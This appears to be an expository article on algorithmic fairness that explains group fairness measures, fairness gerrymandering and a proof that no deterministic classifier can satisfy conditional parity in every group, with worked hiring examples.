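# Why no classifier can be fair to every possible group, and how to set and check fairness guarantees for subgroups

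## Classifiers, groups and measures of unequal treatment

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a person or thing and returns a label. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and American courts to sort defendants awaiting trial into higher and lower risk. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such rules treat people unequally and how to measure and reduce the inequality.

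Much of the field grew out of one dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants risky at about twice the rate of white defendants. The other side answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate (a form of calibration, which is a property of scores rather than of decisions). The two sides had picked different measures, and both claims were true.

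That dispute was about two large groups, and most later work also compares a handful of groups chosen in advance. A more ambitious demand is that a classifier treat people equally inside every group, including groups nobody has thought of. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proved that no classifier of the ordinary kind can do this for a trait such as sex unless its inputs carry no information about the trait or it gives practically everyone the same answer. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) restated the result and concluded that controlling bias within groups requires knowing the groups in advance. The theorem depends on exactly what "equally" and "group" mean.

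### The rule and the sensitive attribute

Suppose an employer has 200 job applicants and knows some facts about each one, such as education, years of experience and a test result. These facts are the applicant's features, written x. A classifier f turns x into a decision, with f(x) = 1 for "accept" and f(x) = 0 for "reject".

A deterministic classifier always gives the same decision for the same features, so two applicants with identical files get the same answer. A randomised classifier gives each set of features x a probability of acceptance, so one of those applicants may be accepted and the other rejected. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) covers both kinds by defining a decision rule as any function of the features with values between 0 and 1. A deterministic rule uses only the values 0 and 1. A system that computes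 a score and accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off is deterministic, however complicated the score.

The sensitive attribute, S, is the trait on which decisions should not depend. Here it is sex, with S = 1 for women and S = 0 for men. S may or may not be among the features. Deleting it from the file does not reliably stop decisions from depending on it, because other features, such as a career break or the name of a school, can predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings".

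### Four measures on one pool of applicants

Some measures also need to know how things turn out. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well and Y = 0 for one who would not. Suppose the employer's classifier produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well (Y = 1) | 40 | 60 |
| Accepted among these | 30 | 45 |
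| Would not do the job well (Y = 0) | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted among these | 6 | 10 |
| Accepted in all | 36 | 55 |

Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, asks for equal acceptance rates:

P(f = 1 | S = 1) = P(f = 1 | S = 0)

The bar means "among people with". Here the rates are 36/100 = 36% and 55/100 = 55%, so parity fails by 19 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to audit language models that screen résumés, with 24,024 Black–White résumé pairs per model. It defines the racial gap as the callback rate for White-coded profiles minus the rate for Black-coded ones. No real system achieves exact equality, so a usable guarantee also needs a tolerance. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic require that the highest group's rate exceed the lowest group's by no more than a chosen amount, which also works for attributes with more than two values.

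Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity for two reasons. An employer can satisfy it by picking qualified men and unqualified women, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Statistical parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. In the table, a rule that accepted exactly the people who would do the job well would accept 40% of women and 60% of men, and so would miss parity by 20 percentage points.

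Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at the people who would do well:

P(f = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) = P(f = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

In the employer example, the rates are 30/40 = 75% for women and 45/60 = 75% for men, so the rule satisfies equal opportunity. The formula is the same as for statistical parity, but with the condition Y = 1 added on both sides. Checking equal opportunity therefore means testing for statistical parity among only the people with Y = 1, here 40 women and 60 men. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also defines it as the parity gap given Y = 1.

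Equalized odds asks for the same thing twice, once among people with Y = 1 and once among people with Y = 0:

P(f = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) = P(f = 1 | S = 0, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The second half fails here because the rule accepts 6/60 = 10% of the women who would not do the job well and 10/40 = 25% of such men. Luo and colleagues score a classifier by the larger of its two gaps, which is 15 points here. The rate among people with Y = 1 is the true positive rate, and the rate among people with Y = 0 is the false positive rate, which ProPublica compared. These three measures are still the usual ones. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports all three in its tests of a new training method, along with two refinements of the first.

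Measures that use Y are limited because somebody has to know Y. An employer, for example, never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives an example from policing, where the data record who was arrested. Arrests are a poor stand-in for who committed a crime if the police watch one group more closely.

Conditional parity asks for equal acceptance rates inside some chosen group G:

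P(f = 1 | S = 1, G) = P(f = 1 | S = 0, G)

Let G be the applicants with at least five years' experience, and suppose it contains 40 of the women and 75 of the men. If the rule accepts 24 of those women and 45 of those men, both rates are 60%, and conditional parity holds in G. Among the less experienced applicants, the rule accepts 12 of the other 60 women (20%) and 10 of the other 25 men (40%), so conditional parity fails there. The rationale for comparing like with like is that some differences between applicants are legitimate grounds for a decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions. However, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that choosing which grounds are legitimate gives the decision maker a way to game the test.

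Alabdulmohsin treats conditional parity as the general case. Take G to be everybody and it becomes statistical parity. Take G to be the people with Y = 1 and it becomes equal opportunity; require it there and among the people with Y = 0 as well, and it becomes equalized odds. (This writes Y as a function of x, as though the features settled the outcome. Usually they do not, and then "people with Y = 1" is a set that nobody can pick out from the application files.)

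### From rate gaps to covariance

The theorem measures unequal treatment by covariance instead of by a gap in rates. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the decision f and the attribute S inside a group G:

Cov(f, S | G) = E[f·S | G] − E[f | G] · E[S | G]

E stands for the average. The average of a yes-or-no quantity is a share, so E[f·S | G] is the share of the group who are women and get in.

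The link to rates takes three lines. Let p be the share of women in G, and let a₁ and a₀ be the acceptance rates of the women and the men. The share who are women and get in is p·a₁. The overall acceptance rate is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. Hence

Cov(f, S | G) = p·a₁ − p·[p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀] = p·(1 − p)·(a₁ − a₀)

The covariance inside a group equals P(S = 1) times P(S = 0) times the gap in acceptance rates, with all three measured inside that group. Luo and colleagues prove the same identity, rearranged to give the size of the gap. In the full pool of 200, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.55) = −0.0475. The definition gives the same figure: 36/200 − (91/200) × (100/200) = 0.18 − 0.2275. The minus sign means that women have the lower acceptance rate.

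So in any group with both women and men, the covariance is zero exactly when women and men have equal acceptance rates. This holds because both variables are yes-or-no; in general, two quantities can have zero covariance and still depend on each other.

The two measures differ when they are not zero. If only 1 applicant in 100 were a woman, the same 19-point gap would give a covariance of about −0.0019, which is about 25 times smaller. The employer could then accept every man and reject every woman while keeping the magnitude of the covariance below 0.01. The factor p·(1 − p) is also zero in a group with no men or no women, so the covariance there is zero whatever the rule does.

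### Two uses of the word "group"

Papers on fairness use "group" to mean either one of the populations being compared or a population within which the comparison is made. Alabdulmohsin's example groups job applicants by country of origin. A rule that applicants from every country must have the same chance of being hired compares the countries with each other. A rule that women and men from the same country must have the same chance makes the comparison within each country, so the employer may still favour some countries over others, for example by preferring citizens.

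The impossibility theorem is about the second kind of demand, which compares S = 1 with S = 0 within each group. Most papers on subgroup fairness make the first kind, which compares each group with the whole population. The best known, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), takes the absolute difference between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiplies it by the group's share of the population, and requires the product to stay below a tolerance for every group in a chosen class. Apart from its sign, that product is the covariance between the decision and membership in the group. The same calculation therefore works for both kinds of demand, with group membership replacing S and the whole population replacing G in the first kind.

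They still behave differently when one combines groups. If every combination of race and sex has the same acceptance rate, then every race and every sex has that rate too, since the larger groups' rates are averages of the smaller groups' rates. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes this point for any number of attributes. Equality inside groups, however, does not guarantee equality overall. Suppose the employer accepted 5 of the 25 less experienced men instead of 10. The rule would then accept 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of the rest among both women and men, but it would accept 36 women and 50 men in total, because more of the men have experience.

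Buyl and De Bie report that in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, although women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments they show. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether one sees discrimination in these figures depends on whether one thinks it is fair to compare men and women within each department, which can't be decided from the figures alone.

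The names of the measures vary between papers, as does the meaning of "group". Alabdulmohsin uses "predictive equality" for equal acceptance rates across groups, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues use it for equal false positive rates. Kearns and colleagues call equal false positive rates "equal opportunity", which for Hardt and colleagues means equal true positive rates. Checking the formula shows which measure a published claim refers to.

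### Fairness gerrymandering

At Berkeley there was a gap overall and little sign of one inside most of those departments. The reverse can happen too, and it is the more worrying case for anyone who has checked only the large groups. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, with the two independent of each other, and a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and nobody else. With 400 applicants:

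| Accepted | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The rule rejects every Black woman and every white man, yet it accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race. An auditor who compares applicants only by sex or only by race therefore finds no difference. The rule also satisfies equal opportunity on each attribute taken alone if half the applicants would do the job well, independently of race and sex.

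Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a wanted result. In their measure Black women, a quarter of the population, have an acceptance rate 50 points below the overall one, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. In the theorem's terms, with S for sex, the place to look is the group of Black applicants. There the gap between women and men is 100 points and the covariance is −1/4, as far below zero as it can go for two yes-or-no variables. Among white applicants it is +1/4. Over the whole pool the two cancel. (Looking inside the group "Black women" would show nothing, because that group contains no men.)

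A rule like this can arise unintentionally, because a learning algorithm that has to satisfy a constraint on averages can do so by offsetting one subgroup against another. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) describes a milder form that one might expect from a lender, which approves men and women at equal rates but women from minorities at a markedly lower rate.

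Checking the four combinations of race and sex as well would catch this rule, but another rule could do the same offsetting within each combination by age, disability or some mix of features that has no name. A longer list of groups would still miss offsetting among groups it leaves out. One could instead require equality in every group at once.

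## Checking whether a promise to every group can be kept: the impossibility proof

An employer's promise to treat women and men equally inside every group of applicants would cover a vast number of groups. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant allow about a million different files, and any set of files counts as a group. The number of such sets has more than 315,000 digits. Nobody can check them one by one, but this isn't necessary, because a known procedure takes almost any classifier and builds a group in which the promise fails.

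### A rule that passes the obvious checks

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants, and their files record only whether they have had a career break and whether they passed a test. The files don't record sex, but women make up 80% of applicants with a break and 20% of those without, regardless of test result. The employer accepts everyone who passed the test and rejects everyone else.

| Type | Career break | Test | Women | Men | q | f |
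|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Passed | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Failed | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | No | Passed | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | No | Failed | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0 |

The column q gives the attribute probability q(x), the chance that a person with features x has S = 1 (here, that the applicant is a woman). Its population average, q̄, is 0.5.

The rule accepts 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men, so statistical parity holds exactly. It also holds among applicants with a career break and among those without one, because the rule accepts half of the women and half of the men in each group.

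Types 1 and 4 together form a group of 100 women and 100 men. The rule accepts type 1 and rejects type 4, so it accepts 80 of the women and 20 of the men. In the group made of types 2 and 3, it accepts 20% of the women and 80% of the men. The covariance between the decision and sex is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 in the first group and −0.15 in the second, and the two cancel over the whole pool.

The proof uses a group made up of accepted applicants who are probably women and rejected applicants who are probably men. If the files recorded sex, the group could contain all the accepted women and all the rejected men, and the gap between women's and men's acceptance rates in it would be 100 points. Here the gap is 60 points because a career break gives only a good guess at sex.

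### The theorem

Alabdulmohsin proved that the same trick works on any deterministic classifier, apart from two exceptions, and put a number on how badly the classifier must fail. The result is Theorem 2 of that paper and Proposition 2 of the later one by Alabdulmohsin and Lucic. (Both papers write γ for q.)

Split the population into two groups, using the features in any way at all. In each group take the covariance between f and q and drop its sign. Then average the two figures, weighting each by its group's share of the population. For some split,

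average |Cov(f, q | group)| ≥ ½ × E|q(x) − q̄| × min(E f, 1 − E f)

The formula uses q(x), the fraction of people with file x who are women, where the definition of conditional parity uses S, but the covariance is the same. Everyone with the same file gets the same decision, so the share of a group who are women and get in is equal to both the average of f·q and the average of f·S over that group.

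The factor E|q(x) − q̄| measures how much the files reveal about sex. It is the average distance between the chance that an applicant with a given file is a woman and the share of women overall. In the example, this distance is 0.3 for every type. The factor is zero when the files reveal nothing about sex, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the applicants are women and every file reveals the applicant's sex. It also equals 2·q̄·(1 − q̄) times the largest gap in acceptance rates that any rule could produce from the same files. In the example, the rule with the largest gap accepts everyone with a career break, who make up 80% of women and 20% of men. The gap is 0.6, and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

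The factor min(E f, 1 − E f) is the smaller of the share of applicants accepted and the share rejected. It measures how far the classifier is from giving everyone the same answer, and it cannot exceed 0.5. The ½ at the front comes from a rough step at the end of the proof.

For the employer's rule, the theorem's lower bound is ½ × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The split into types 1 and 4 against types 2 and 3 has an average of 0.15, twice that.

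The bound on covariance can be converted into a gap in acceptance rates, which is easier to picture. The gap in a group is its covariance divided by the product of the shares of women and men. That product is at most ¼, so the average gap is at least four times the bound. Here the average gap must be at least 30 percentage points, and it is actually 60. If an employer accepted only 2% of applicants and the files revealed sex just as well, the bound would fall to 0.003. The average gap would still be at least 1.2 points, which is large compared with an acceptance rate of 2%.

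The failure also can't be confined to a handful of people. At least one of the two groups must contribute at least half of the weighted average, and the covariance of two yes-or-no variables is never larger than ¼ in absolute value. That group's share of the population is therefore at least twice the bound, or 15% in the example. So giving small groups less weight, as Kearns and colleagues' measure and several others do, doesn't solve the problem.

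### The proof

Let W be the group of accepted applicants whose q is above average and rejected applicants whose q is below average. Let W̄ be everyone else. In the example, W consists of types 1 and 4.

Take any number β strictly between 0 and 1. Since f is either 0 or 1, f − β is positive for accepted applicants and negative for rejected ones. So W is exactly the set where

(q − q̄)(f − β) > 0

and in W̄ the product is zero or negative. This holds for every β in that range, which leaves β free for later.

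The proof needs one identity. For any group G, write q_G and f_G for the averages of q and f inside it. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

E[(q − q̄)(f − β) | G] = Cov(f, q | G) + (q_G − q̄)(f_G − β)

The size of f − β is 1 − β for accepted applicants and β for rejected ones, so it is never below m = min(β, 1 − β). Write D_G for the average of |q − q̄| inside G. In W the product on the left is positive, so its average is at least m·D_W. In W̄ it is never positive, and its average is at most −m·D_W̄. Putting these into the identity gives

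Cov(f, q | W) ≥ m·D_W − (q_W − q̄)(f_W − β)

Cov(f, q | W̄) ≤ −m·D_W̄ − (q_W̄ − q̄)(f_W̄ − β)

Without their last terms these two lines would nearly finish the proof, since they would make the covariance clearly positive in W and clearly negative in W̄. The last terms could have either sign, and the free choice of β gets rid of them. Set β halfway between the acceptance rates of the two groups:

β = ½(f_W + f_W̄)

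Let d = f_W − f_W̄. Then f_W − β = d/2 and f_W̄ − β = −d/2, and the two inequalities become

Cov(f, q | W) ≥ m·D_W − ½·d·(q_W − q̄)

Cov(f, q | W̄) ≤ −m·D_W̄ + ½·d·(q_W̄ − q̄)

(Anyone following the printed proofs should know that both papers have the wrong sign on the last term for W, and that the 2021 paper also has a wrong subscript in the last term for W̄. The terms do not cancel as printed. The theorem is unaffected.)

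Now let w be the share of the population in W. The absolute value of a number is at least the number itself and at least its negative, so

w·|Cov(f, q | W)| + (1 − w)·|Cov(f, q | W̄)|

≥ w·Cov(f, q | W) − (1 − w)·Cov(f, q | W̄)

≥ m·[w·D_W + (1 − w)·D_W̄] − ½·d·[w·(q_W − q̄) + (1 − w)·(q_W̄ − q̄)]

The bracket after m is the average of |q − q̄| over the whole population. The bracket after d is zero, because the weighted average of q over the two groups is q̄. What remains is

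average |Cov(f, q | group)| ≥ m × E|q(x) − q̄|

Finally, we replace m, which depends on W, with a lower bound that depends only on the overall acceptance rate, E f. This rate is w·f_W + (1 − w)·f_W̄, which is at most f_W + f_W̄ = 2β. Likewise, the overall rejection rate is at most 2(1 − β). So m is at least half of min(E f, 1 − E f), which proves the theorem.

If f gives everyone the same answer, the bound is zero and there is nothing to prove. If W contains everybody or nobody, we have only one group to consider, and setting β equal to the overall acceptance rate removes the last term.

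In the example, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, so β = m = 0.5 and the bound before the last step is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which the split achieves exactly. Only the last step loses the factor of two.

The proof uses the assumption that the classifier is deterministic to put a minimum on the size of f − β. A lottery that accepted every applicant with probability β would make that difference zero.

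### The converse

The theorem allows two exceptions, and conditional parity holds in both. In the first, q(x) = q̄ for practically every file, so the files carry no information about sex. The average of f·q in any group G is then q̄ times the average of f, so the covariance is zero. In the second, f gives practically everyone the same answer, and a constant has zero covariance with anything.

If neither condition holds, both factors in the bound are positive, and the classifier treats S = 1 and S = 0 unequally in some group. So a deterministic classifier treats them equally in every group exactly when its inputs carry no information about S or its decisions are constant. Alabdulmohsin derives the converse from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that nothing computed from x can carry more information about S than x does.

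The converse covers only groups that can be identified from the features. Applicants who would do well in the job are not such a group, because an applicant's file doesn't include later performance. Among these applicants, women and men may have different files even if sex and files are unrelated in the whole pool.

### A shorter argument without a sensitive attribute

No classifier that accepts some applicants and rejects others can keep a promise that every group's acceptance rate will match the overall rate. The accepted applicants are themselves a group, since the classifier picks them out from their features, and their acceptance rate is 100%. The rejected applicants are also a group, with an acceptance rate of 0%.

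Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others has a 100-point gap in acceptance rates between those two groups. The measure of Kearns and colleagues multiplies a group's share of applicants by the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If a classifier accepts a share a of applicants, the accepted group therefore scores a(1 − a), which is largest, at ¼, when the classifier accepts half. None of this depends on information about sex, so here a deterministic classifier can avoid the gap only by giving everyone the same answer.

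This argument doesn't settle the comparison of women with men. Among accepted applicants, both sexes have an acceptance rate of 100%, and among rejected applicants both have a rate of 0%, so conditional parity holds in each group. A group that shows a gap between women and men has to mix accepted and rejected applicants in the right proportions, which requires some clue to who is a woman. This is why the theorem, unlike the shorter argument, depends on q.

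*Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2025) recounts how the same point came up a century ago in probability theory. Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of 0s and 1s is random if a gambler gains nothing by choosing which places in it to bet on, so the frequency of 1s must be the same in every selection of places. But if any selection is allowed, one of them picks out exactly the 1s, so only endless 0s or endless 1s would count as random. Later mathematicians fixed the definition by limiting the selections, for instance to those a computer could carry out.

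If the sequence is a list of decisions and the selections are groups, this becomes the argument about the accepted and the rejected. Derr and Williamson conclude that "perfectly fair" data, meaning data that do not depend on any group, either do not exist or are statistically useless.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria is enough, even with only two populations. In the paper, a criterion is a function of the features, and it holds when the function has the same average in both populations. For statistical parity, that function is the classifier itself. The paper represents the difference between the two populations as a vector, so a criterion holds when it is at right angles to that vector. If the populations differ at all, the criterion that points along the vector fails, however many others hold.

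In the employer's case, women and men are equally likely to have passed the test, but women are more likely to have had a career break (80% against 20%). This kind of failure is weaker evidence against the classifier than the theorem's name suggests, because it comes from a difference in the applicants' files that would exist whatever the employer decided. Matsui Smola and Smola trace the unfairness to the data. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the worst remaining difference shrinks as one adds well-chosen criteria.

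### Whether the failing group matters

In the example, W consists of applicants who had a career break and passed the test, and applicants who had no break and failed it. It is hard to think of a reason to protect this group. Its members have nothing in common except that the recipe put them in W, and a classifier with different decisions would have a different W.

Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal that appeared in the Berkeley admissions figures, is a parallel case. *Viewing Simpson's Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2018) gives an example in which 70% of treated men recover against 60% of untreated men, and 30% of treated women against 20% of untreated women. Overall, though, only 40% of treated patients recover, against 50% of untreated patients. The same percentages can describe two packs of cards marked with red and blue circles, where no one would think of a medical explanation.

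Wijayatunga argues that for two yes-or-no variables without an extreme dependence, there are always infinitely many ways to define a third that reverses their association in both halves of the data. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether such a reversal means anything. W needs the same judgment, even though it has to be readable from the files and Wijayatunga's third variable does not.

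Kearns and colleagues have a different objection to protecting every group. They point out that any imperfect classifier can be accused of unfairness towards "the subgroup of individuals defined ex-post as the set of individuals it misclassified". They call this "overfitting" a fairness constraint, by analogy with a model that has learned random quirks in its training data.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate a similar point with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could expect. The mayor of the first city may still complain that the forecast was 80% on its two dry days but only 20% on the other city's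 dry days, though nobody could have known beforehand which days would be dry.

This objection applies to the misclassified and the sunny days, but not to W, because the employer can compute W from the files and the decisions before anyone has started work. If next year's applicants resemble this year's, types 1 and 4 will show the same 60-point gap. So W is a real pattern in how the rule treats people, and the better reason to ignore it is that it has no claim to protection.

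Repairing W leads to a gap in another group. Equal rates in the group of types 1 and 4 require the same decision for both types, and likewise for types 2 and 3. Suppose the employer now accepts types 1 and 4 and rejects types 2 and 3. This closes the gap in W, but it rejects half of those who passed the test and accepts half of those who failed it. Applying the recipe to the new rule gives a new failing group, types 1 and 3, with rates of 80% for women and 20% for men. Repairing that group too would require the same decision for all four types.

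Offsetting between groups also happens in real data. Alabdulmohsin trained three kinds of classifier on the Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and adjusted each for overall statistical parity between women and men. All three adjustments increased gender bias among American Indians. Requiring parity within each racial group corrected this, with a negligible effect on accuracy. The recipe for W doesn't distinguish a group like American Indians from one like types 1 and 4, so somebody has to decide which kinds of group count.

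### What has to be "known in advance"

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic conclude that the groups "have to be known in advance". This could mean that we must list the groups one by one, restrict them to a class, or fix them before training the classifier. Only the restriction to a class follows from the theorem.

Their own algorithm does need a list of non-overlapping groups, and it learns a separate adjustment for each. Other methods work without a list. For example, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers to have approximately equal false positive rates across every group definable by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes and a cut-off. There are infinitely many weightings, so no one could have listed the groups.

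Restricting the groups to a class, meaning a collection given by a rule, can let a classifier satisfy a guarantee it would otherwise fail. In the employer's example, the four types can be combined into 15 groups. Nine of these come from fixing the career break, the test result, both or neither, such as everyone, applicants with a break, and applicants with a break who passed. Accepting everyone who passed satisfies conditional parity in all nine but fails in the other six.

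A promise restricted to groups of the first sort would therefore be exactly true. With 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about 3.5 billion such groups, and the promise would still have a definite meaning. But the restriction only makes the promise possible to keep. Another classifier could break it, and the restriction leaves out some groups that are easy to describe. For example, one of the six failures is the group of applicants who passed the test or had no career break, where the rule accepts 83% of women and 56% of men.

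The restriction has to stop people from defining groups by the classifier's decisions. Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes alone, while the classifier may use other features too, so an auditor usually cannot define a group as "the accepted applicants". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow only groups that a limited family of computations can identify, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees.

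Their reason for the limit is not the one in the theorem. They want calibrated predictions, and the true probabilities are calibrated in every group, so a predictor that satisfies everybody does exist. The trouble is that nobody can learn it from a small sample. With acceptance rates no amount of data would help, because only the exceptions satisfy every group. (The amount of data also limits how rich a class one can check.)

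The theorem is about a finished classifier and the groups used to judge its fairness, so it gives no reason to fix the groups before training. The algorithms in both papers start from an already trained classifier and use the groups only to adjust its output.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) goes further by covering groups that "do not need to be identified in advance". Once a model is in use, outsiders can submit a group of any complexity, together with a model that makes fewer errors on it. If the improvement is confirmed on held-out test data, the developer adds the submitted model to the existing one.

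This is good evidence that a guarantee need not fix its groups before training, but it concerns errors, not acceptance rates. As Globus-Harris and colleagues observe, the best possible model has the lowest error in every group at once, so successive improvements can all move towards the same model. Repairs to acceptance rates have no such shared endpoint except a constant decision. New groups can still be added later under a parity guarantee, as long as they belong to a class of groups for which a useful classifier can satisfy parity.

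Settling the class of groups before anyone looks at the decisions also keeps people from choosing groups based on the results. Derr and Williamson note that once a sequence is known, it is easy to construct a set of selections that makes it count as random. Von Mises therefore wanted the selections chosen first. With the 15 groups in the example, an employer who chose after seeing the decisions could report only the nine that pass, and a critic could report only the six that fail.

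## Trying the exceptions: features without group information, constant decisions and lotteries

An employer that wants to promise parity in every possible group can try removing all information about sex from its application files, giving every applicant the same answer, or deciding by lottery, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only deterministic classifiers. Removing the information seems to restrict the employer least, because it can then use any rule it likes.

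### Removing information about sex

The usual measure of how much a file x reveals about sex is mutual information:

I(S; x) = E[q·log(q/q̄) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q̄))]

Here q stands for q(x). The expression in square brackets is never negative, and it is zero only where q = q̄. So the mutual information is zero exactly when the chance that the applicant is a woman is the same for practically every file, which is the theorem's first exception.

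Real files rarely reach zero, but getting close helps. Take any group G with acceptance rate f_G. Subtracting a constant from q doesn't change a covariance, so

Cov(f, q | G) = E[(f − f_G)(q − q̄) | G]

Both f and f_G lie between 0 and 1, so f − f_G is never larger than 1 in size. Hence

|Cov(f, q | G)| ≤ E[|q − q̄| | G]

Now split the population into any number of groups and average both sides, weighting each group by its share. The right-hand side becomes an average over everybody:

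average |Cov(f, q | group)| ≤ E|q(x) − q̄|

The theorem's lower bound contains the same factor. For an employer who accepts half the applicants, the worst split therefore has an average covariance between E|q − q̄|/4 and E|q − q̄|. Halving E|q − q̄| halves both bounds.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds this factor using the mutual information I. With natural logarithms, E|q − q̄| is at most √(I/2). In the four-type example, I is 0.193, so the bound is 0.31, close to the true value of 0.3. Because of the square root, the information must fall to a hundredth of its value to reduce the bound to a tenth.

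The average can be low even if a few files are very revealing. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, 1% of applicants mention a women's or men's sports team, which reveals their sex, and all other files give no information about sex. Then E|q − q̄| is only 0.005, but the employer could still accept every woman and reject every man within that 1%.

Deleting a feature can also meet the condition without changing any decisions. The four-type employer already ignores career breaks, so it accepts the same people if it deletes them from the files. Only the test result is then left, q is 0.5 for everyone, and parity holds in every group that the files can define. But anyone who knows from elsewhere who had a career break can combine the old types 1 and 4 again and find the same 60-point gap.

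### One cleaned file for many users

A regulator or data supplier could remove group information from the data once and share only the result, called a fair representation, so that nobody who uses it can discriminate. Zemel and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2013, hoped it would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, prove that no such guarantee holds for every pool of applicants unless the cleaning gives everybody the same record. With any other cleaning, a classifier built on the cleaned records can have a parity gap of more than 90 percentage points for some pool of applicants.

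If two people's cleaned records differ, there is a pool of people in which some rule accepts everyone of one sex and no one of the other. When the two are a woman and a man, the pool contains only women with her record and men with his, and the rule accepts one record and rejects the other. When both are women, any man's record must differ from at least one of theirs, so the same construction works with him and that woman.

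Lechner and Ben-David concede that such an extreme pool is unlikely, but argue that any change in who applies is likely to affect fairness. Their example is training data with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 loan applicants. A change in headcounts alone would not break parity, because parity compares rates within each group. Parity can fail when the mix of applicants within either group changes. Suppose the cleaned files record only a test result, and women and men passed equally often when the supplier cleaned the data. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men who apply for a later vacancy have passed, accepting everyone who passed produces a 20-point gap in acceptance rates.

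Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that parity for every classifier is possible when the pool is fixed and known. A supplier therefore has to state which pool its guarantee covers.

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee this way. If somebody knows the outcomes, a trivial solution for a single task is to tell the employer only whether each applicant would do the job well. Any rule must then treat everyone with Y = 1 alike and everyone with Y = 0 alike. But a file with only that information is little use for a second task, such as predicting who will stay for two years. Lechner and Ben-David prove that, for two different tasks that are not exact opposites, no cleaned file can both allow a perfect classifier for each task and guarantee equalized odds on both tasks for every classifier, unless women and men have equal success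 rates at both. The perfect classifier for each task would have to satisfy equalized odds on the other, which is possible only with equal success rates.

Checking features one at a time and removing those that reveal group membership doesn't work either. Suppose half the women and half the men passed a test, and half of each group hold a driving licence. If the women with a licence are exactly the ones who passed, and the men with a licence are exactly the ones who failed, neither fact alone reveals anything about a person's sex, but the two together determine it. Lechner and Ben-David prove more generally that two features can each be harmless alone but allow the greatest possible unfairness together.

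### Checking that the files are clean

Even for a fixed pool, somebody has to verify that women's and men's files look alike. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify this when files can take infinitely many values, as they can if they include exact incomes. If the number of possible files is finite, a finite list is enough. The four-type employer needs to compare the share of women with the share of men at only three types, because the shares add up to 100% and so determine the fourth. Files with twenty yes-or-no facts would require 1,048,575 comparisons.

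A more obvious check is to compare the average of every feature between the two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola tried this on three datasets: Adult (men and women), COMPAS (Black and white defendants) and Californian census data on income (white and non-white respondents). They matched the groups so that all the feature averages agreed exactly. A test sensitive to any difference between distributions still told the groups apart in all three.

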